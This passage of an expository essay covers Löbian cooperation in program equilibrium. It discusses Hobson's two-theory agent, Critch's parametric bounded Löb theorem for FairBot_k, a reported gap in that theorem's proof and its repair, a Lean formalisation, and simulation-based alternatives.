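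Donald Hobson later proposed an agent that defects against CooperateBot without checking how its opponent treats DefectBot. Hobson was concerned that a real opponent might notice something strange about a situation in which DefectBot's code had replaced the agent's own. The proposed agent is meant to defect against opponents whose cooperation is too easy to prove. It uses a weak theory W and a strong theory S, for example PA and PA+1. If W proves that the opponent cooperates, the agent defects. If only S proves this, the agent cooperates, and if neither does, it defects.

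For a match between two such agents, Hobson assumed that all four theories prove only true statements, but suspected that a weaker assumption would be enough. Suppose one agent's W proved that the other cooperates. The first agent would defect, and because W is sound, the other would cooperate and get 0. But the other cooperates only if its own S proves that the first cooperates, which a sound S can't do if the first defects. So neither W finds a proof that the other agent cooperates. If each S can prove that the other agent's W finds no such proof, the two agents act like a pair of FairBots and cooperate.

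Safety requires less than this, because an agent of this kind cooperates only on a proof in its own S. If W proves something false, the agent may defect needlessly, but it can't get 0 as a result. Unlike FairBot's cooperation, though, this agent's cooperation depends on W's consistency. If W is inconsistent, it proves that every opponent cooperates, and the agent always defects.

The commenter who suggested Δ2-soundness, in reply to Hobson's remark about a weaker assumption, also objected that Hobson's agent goes too far by defecting against some FairBots. A FairBot that uses a theory T cooperates with Hobson's agent only if T proves that the agent cooperates. To prove this, T must prove that W does not prove FairBot's cooperation. An inconsistent W would prove FairBot's cooperation, so T must prove that W is consistent. If T and W are both PA, T can't prove this, and the two agents defect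 against each other.

This failure follows from Barasz and colleagues' theorem about agents that check only how their opponent acts towards them. With PA and PA+1 as its theories, Hobson's agent is one of these, so it can't both defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA. It is also less safe than PrudentBot when the theory is unsound. If W is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, adding the axiom Con(W) gives an inconsistent theory S. S proves that DefectBot cooperates and W doesn't, so Hobson's agent cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects with the same two theories because it looks for a proof of its opponent's cooperation in W, the weaker one.

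## Do the guarantees survive when agents can search only proofs of limited length?

Real programs can't search forever, so FairBot_k checks every text of up to k symbols and defects if none proves that its opponent cooperates. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected such limited agents to cooperate with their copies too. Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof and suspected that nobody had written one up because the claim might be false.

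Löb's theorem does not settle whether the guarantees survive. Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". T can prove □_k p(k) → p(k) from the code. But Löb's theorem requires □p(k) → p(k), where the proof of p(k) may have any length, and FairBot_k does not search proofs longer than k.

Replacing □ with □_k in Löb's theorem makes the theorem false. Suppose T is consistent and k is 1,000. There are finitely many texts of up to 1,000 symbols, so T can prove, case by case, that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. T therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then 0 = 1", but it does not prove 0 = 1.

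### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch's solution is to treat k as a variable and reason about all its values at once. The example above then no longer works, because "for every k, no text of up to k symbols proves 0 = 1" is just Con(T), which a consistent T can't prove. Critch calls the result Parametric Bounded Löb:

> Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that T proves "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

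For FairBot_k, f(k) is k. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), presents the theorem as applying to theorem provers and formal verification software.

T must meet some efficiency conditions. It must be able to represent every computable function and to write a number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does (a million takes 20 digits). It must also allow abbreviations, so that a proof needs to spell out a long expression only once. Finally, if a sentence has a proof of n symbols, T must be able to prove, in at most E(n) symbols, that such a proof exists, and T must also prove that it can do this. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practice. "Fast enough" means that f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c.

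The proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem while keeping count of symbols:

1. Choose a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Construct a formula L(k) that T proves equivalent to □_g(k) L(k) → p(k).
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. T can prove that this proof exists in E(g(k)) symbols. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k), which for large k has fewer than f(k) symbols.
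3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. T has now proved □_g(k) L(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to L(k), for all large k in a single proof.
4. Applying that single proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. For large k, L(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and T can prove this too.
5. From steps 3 and 4, T proves p(k) for every k above some k̂.

FairBot_k needs a proof of p(k) that is at most k symbols long. Critch estimates that if the general proof has N symbols, the proof for a particular k has at most about 2N + log k, plus a constant. Suppose N is a million and k is 3 million. The proof for this k then has at most about 2 million symbols, so FairBot_k finds it, or a shorter one, provided that 3 million is also above k̂. Larger values of k leave more room because log k grows much more slowly than k.

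Each copy then returns C because its search has succeeded. For the FairBot without a limit, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives a proof of cooperation from Löb's theorem, but then concludes that both programs output C by assuming that T is sound. That assumption is unnecessary with or without a limit.

Critch also proves that two different programs cooperate if each cooperates on finding a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. The result requires each program's limit on proof length to grow with the length of its opponent's code. Otherwise an agent limited to proofs of 1,000 symbols could meet an opponent whose own limit is a 2,000-digit number, and it could not write down the sentence it needs to prove.

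### Could the threshold be infinite?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepts that Critch's theorem may be true but doubts that it applies to programs we can run. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary natural numbers, but also of other structures, which contain extra "non-standard" numbers larger than every ordinary one. An agent that reasons in PA can't tell which structure it is reasoning about. Stevens therefore worries that the threshold k̂ might be non-standard. If so, every FairBot_k we could build would have a k below k̂, and finding the proof of cooperation would take more steps than any real computer could complete.

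The answer depends on the position of "there is a number k̂" in the theorem, which is outside "T proves" in both Stevens's and Critch's statements. It is therefore a claim in ordinary mathematics about which proofs exist, and k̂ is an ordinary number whose digits appear in the sentence that T proves. A proof is a finite text, so it can't contain a non-standard number. FairBot_k only checks texts, so it doesn't need to identify the structure its axioms describe.

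Critch's theorem gives an ordinary number k̂ such that T proves p(k) for every k > k̂. Stevens's worry would be real if we knew only that T proves "there is a k̂ such that p(k) holds for every k > k̂", because T could prove this without proving it for any particular k̂. For example, take PA+¬Con(PA), and let q(k) say that some number up to k codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. This theory proves that such a code exists, so it proves that q(k) holds for all k above some threshold, but q(k) is false for every ordinary k. If we knew only that T proves the existence claim, we would need T to be sound to infer that some ordinary k̂ exists, even without knowing its value, and cooperation would then depend on soundness.

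### A gap in the published proof

A different problem with the theorem became known in July 2026. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model checking a list of open problems, found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine's list now includes the open problem of establishing, for a specific proof system, the "internal domination" that the theorem requires.

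Levine doesn't define "internal domination", but it most plausibly means that T itself proves that one function outgrows another. This reading fits a step that Critch's proof takes several times, in which Critch observes that one function exceeds another for all large k and then uses this inequality inside T. The inequality may be true even if T can't prove it.

The theorem can fail even when f does grow fast enough. Let f(k) be the output of a program that returns 0 if some number up to k codes a T-proof of 0 = 1, and returns k otherwise. If T is consistent, f(k) always equals k, so f grows fast enough. Now let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k codes a T-proof of 0 = 1. T proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, because either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and no proof has 0 symbols. If the theorem held for this f, T would prove p(k) for all large k, and hence its own consistency,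 which no consistent T can do.

For FairBot_k, the gap looks much less serious, because f(k) is k and T only has to prove that k eventually exceeds the proof length needed to check some very short proofs. PA can prove this if E is a polynomial.

Even with the repair, the theorem doesn't give a value for k̂. Levine wants an explicit value for two copies of FairBot_k and, more generally, a bound on how much longer the proof of the conclusion in Löb's theorem can be than the proof of the hypothesis. As a first step, Levine suggests programming a limited proof search in a weak theory and recording the smallest k at which two given agents cooperate.

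### A concrete theory, and a match that consistency decides

Critch assumes the efficiency conditions for an unspecified theory. Duclaux and colleagues choose a specific theory and prove what they need about it in the proof-checking language Lean. Their theory is PA with two extra constants, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Critch expects E to be linear, while they prove that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough. That result takes up 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

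Their proof that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate doesn't give the threshold for k either. The degree-16 bound would not give a practical threshold, because (log k)^16 exceeds k until k reaches about 10^32. The true threshold may be far lower.

Duclaux and colleagues also settle a match that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. FairBot_k, which they call DupocBot, plays against its mirror image CupodBot_k, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Swapping C and D throughout a proof in their theory gives another valid proof of the same length. It also turns the sentence that FairBot_k tries to prove ("CupodBot_k cooperates") into the sentence that CupodBot_k tries to prove ("FairBot_k defects"). So either both searches succeed or both fail:

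| Both searches | FairBot_k | CupodBot_k |
|---|---|---|
| succeed | C | D |
| fail | D | C |

If both searches succeeded, FairBot_k would have proved that CupodBot_k cooperates, which would be false. Duclaux and colleagues rule this out because their theory is sound, so FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates for every k.

Consistency would have been enough to keep CupodBot_k from exploiting FairBot_k here. Suppose both searches succeed. CupodBot_k has found a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot_k defects. But the theory can also prove in about E(k) symbols that FairBot_k cooperates, by checking the proof that FairBot_k found. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction of about k + E(k) symbols. If the theory contained a short enough contradiction, both searches would succeed and CupodBot_k would exploit FairBot_k.

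### Proving that a search fails

Some matches remain undecided because showing that a search has failed can require a long proof. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, so a sound theory has no such proof. The program therefore defects, but every proof that it does so has more than k symbols.

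FairBot_k faces this difficulty against CupodTrollBot_k, which defects only if it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot_k's. It finds no such proof about FairBot_k, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k must find a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot_k's search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. Otherwise, FairBot_k defects against a cooperator.

Nobody knows which happens. Let Con_n(T) be the sentence "no T-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". A consistent T proves Con_n(T) for each particular n, since there are finitely many texts to check, so Gödel's second theorem is no obstacle. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot_k did find its proof about CupodTrollBot_k, their theory would prove Con_n in about n symbols, for n close to k. They cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that a proof of Con_n needs at least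 n^ε symbols, for some constant ε above 0, but whether about n symbols are enough is unknown.

The 2021 revision of Barasz and colleagues' paper describes bounded versions of its results as still unproved. There is now a proof of the bounded result for FairBot, but a PrudentBot that makes both its tests in a single theory with limit k has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large k, this PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_k and with its own copy if the proofs of failure fit within the limit. If they don't fit, the agents in both pairings defect. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot in either case.

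A second, stronger theory would help PrudentBot, as it does when proofs can be any length. T with the added axiom Con(T) can prove in a few lines that no search in T finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates, however large the limit. Duclaux and colleagues give all their programs the same theory, so their PrudentBot can't use a second one.

### Theories whose contradictions are long

FairBot_k also needs weaker assumptions to be safe, because its search is limited. Without a limit, a single contradiction in T makes FairBot cooperate with everyone. FairBot_k can be safe even if T is inconsistent, provided that every proof of a contradiction in T is long.

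Suppose k is 1,000,000 and the opponent halts and defects. Writing out the opponent's run step by step gives a proof in T that it defects, which takes, say, 10,000 symbols. If FairBot_k cooperates, it has found a proof in T of at most 1,000,000 symbols that the opponent cooperates. Combining the two proofs takes perhaps another 100 symbols and gives a proof of a contradiction in at most 1,010,100 symbols. So if T has no proof of a contradiction that short, FairBot_k will not cooperate with this opponent, even if T has a longer one of, say, 2 million symbols.

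Two such FairBots also cooperate by the Löbian argument if k is above the threshold, because the proof Critch constructs doesn't depend on T being consistent. T proves every statement, but the proofs that would make them cooperate with DefectBot are too long for them to find.

Raising k helps FairBot_k recognise more cooperators, but it also lets it find longer contradictions. The opponent's running time also matters. An opponent that searches proofs of up to a million symbols, in an alphabet of 100 symbols, has 10^2,000,000 texts of the maximum length alone to check. If it defects because that search fails, a step-by-step record of its run would be too long for any computer to store. Unless there is a shorter proof that it defects, the argument protects FairBot_k only if T has no contradiction up to that length. In practice, that condition is hard to distinguish from full consistency.

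Limiting proof length doesn't protect FairBot_k from false theorems about opponents that never halt if those theorems have short proofs. In PA+¬Con(PA), the false axiom lets FairBot_k prove in only a few steps that ContradictionBot cooperates, so it finds the proof at moderate values of k and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues avoid such cases by admitting only programs that halt against one another.

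### Agents that don't search for proofs

An agent doesn't need a theory if it runs its opponent's code and copies the result. Each such program has some small probability of acting without simulating, which stops two of them from simulating each other forever. Levine describes this design, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have characterised its equilibria.

Suppose the program cooperates with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two copies meet, the chain of nested simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players get 2. Against DefectBot, the program defects 95% of the time and gets 0.95 on average, instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. It is slightly exploitable, but no false axiom can make this worse, because the program only has to run its opponent's code correctly.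 Levine notes that proponents consider simulation more robust than the Löbian approach. The weak point of simulation is an opponent that takes too long to run, such as one that searches proofs up to a million symbols long.

Agents that reason with probabilities have weaker guarantees so far. Levine suggests logical induction, which assigns prices to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It sets the prices so that no efficient trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits by betting against them. An agent could use the price of "my opponent cooperates" as its confidence that the opponent will cooperate. But if it cooperates at a confidence of 0.9, it accepts a 10% chance, by its own estimate, of getting 0.

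*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a theory that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which avoids some of the limits that Gödel's theorems place on ordinary theories. The paper proves that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it. The theory's developers had also not worked out whether it solves a related problem, how an agent can trust a modified version of itself. Löb's theorem fails in theories of this kind, but Payor's lemma might still prove that two agents reasoning with them cooperate.
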